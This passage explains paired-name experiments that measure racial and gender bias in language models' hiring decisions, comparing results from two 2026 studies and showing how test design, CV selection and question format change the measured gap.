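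Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this design with 14 language models. They made four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone screen.

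GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these results are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

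Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and suggest that changes to the later stages of training caused it. The results fit that explanation, but they include only one model from the older generation.

Only pairs with different decisions contribute to the gap:

gap = (pairs where only the White name advances − pairs where only the Black name advances) / all pairs

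For GPT-3.5 this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12%. The counts for two other models can be worked out from their gaps:

| Model | Pairs with different decisions | Name that advanced more often in those pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,396 (5.8%) | White, 68% | 2.12 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,643 (15.2%) | Black, 60% | 3.01 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 547 (2.3%) | Black, 65% | 0.67 points |

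Llama has the largest gap in selection rates, even though the decisions that changed with the name favored one group less heavily than they did for the other models. Its gap is large because the name changed its decisions so often. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the CV is close to the model's threshold, so the gap depends on how many borderline CVs the test contains. Giving both groups the same CVs removes the difference between their pools, but the choice of CVs still affects the gap.

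In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that names had almost no effect. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For hiring, they used 12 CVs and presented each under 40 different names, with each name signalling one of four racial or ethnic groups and one of two genders. The models rated a CV from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist it, or ranked four candidates.

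None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. In shortlisting, the gap was 0.2 points against Black names, with an interval from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 points in their favour.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test. If it had the same gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's test and the other four models had none, the average over the five would be about 0.2 points, at the edge of their interval. It is also possible that few of the 12 CVs were borderline.

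Earlier experiments disagree more sharply. Vohra and Ravikiran list some that found favouritism towards women and minorities and others that found penalties against minority applicants, though both sets showed the model one application at a time. In one study, the model favoured some groups when it compared candidates but penalised them when it set their salaries. These experiments used different models, names, CVs and questions all at once, so nobody can tell from them which difference matters most.

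The format of the question can make a test useless. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four CVs that differed only in the name, the models ranked them as tied every time. They also tied CVs that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence that the models treat race specially. To get a usable ranking, the researchers mixed CVs of different quality and made each race appear equally often at each quality level and each place in the list. In this test, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to that of any group of names.

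The measured bias also depends on which groups are compared. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to the same CVs without names. Adding a name, whether male or female, lowered one Gemini model's rating of an underqualified CV and raised a Claude model's rating of a well-qualified one. Comparing only male and female names would miss either effect if it were the same size for both. A DeepSeek model rated the well-qualified CV higher only when the added name was female, so that comparison would show a gap.

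Even a paired experiment can mislead if the groups being compared have different CVs. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of the hiring test with reworded instructions, using a subset in which the Black and White names were on different CVs. Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the CVs under Black names had already scored lower with the original wording, averaging 2.96 against 3.39 for those under White names. When the researchers compared the same CVs, the new wording changed the racial gap by 0.01 points.

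A name experiment can't replace an audit of real applicants, because their CVs differ in more than their names. If the tool in the first example ignored names, it would pass a name experiment, but its impact ratio would still be 0.69. If it had Claude 3 Haiku's preference for female names, and this raised the women's selection rate by 5.8 points, the ratio would be 0.82. The tool would then satisfy the four-fifths rule by treating women and men with the same CV differently.
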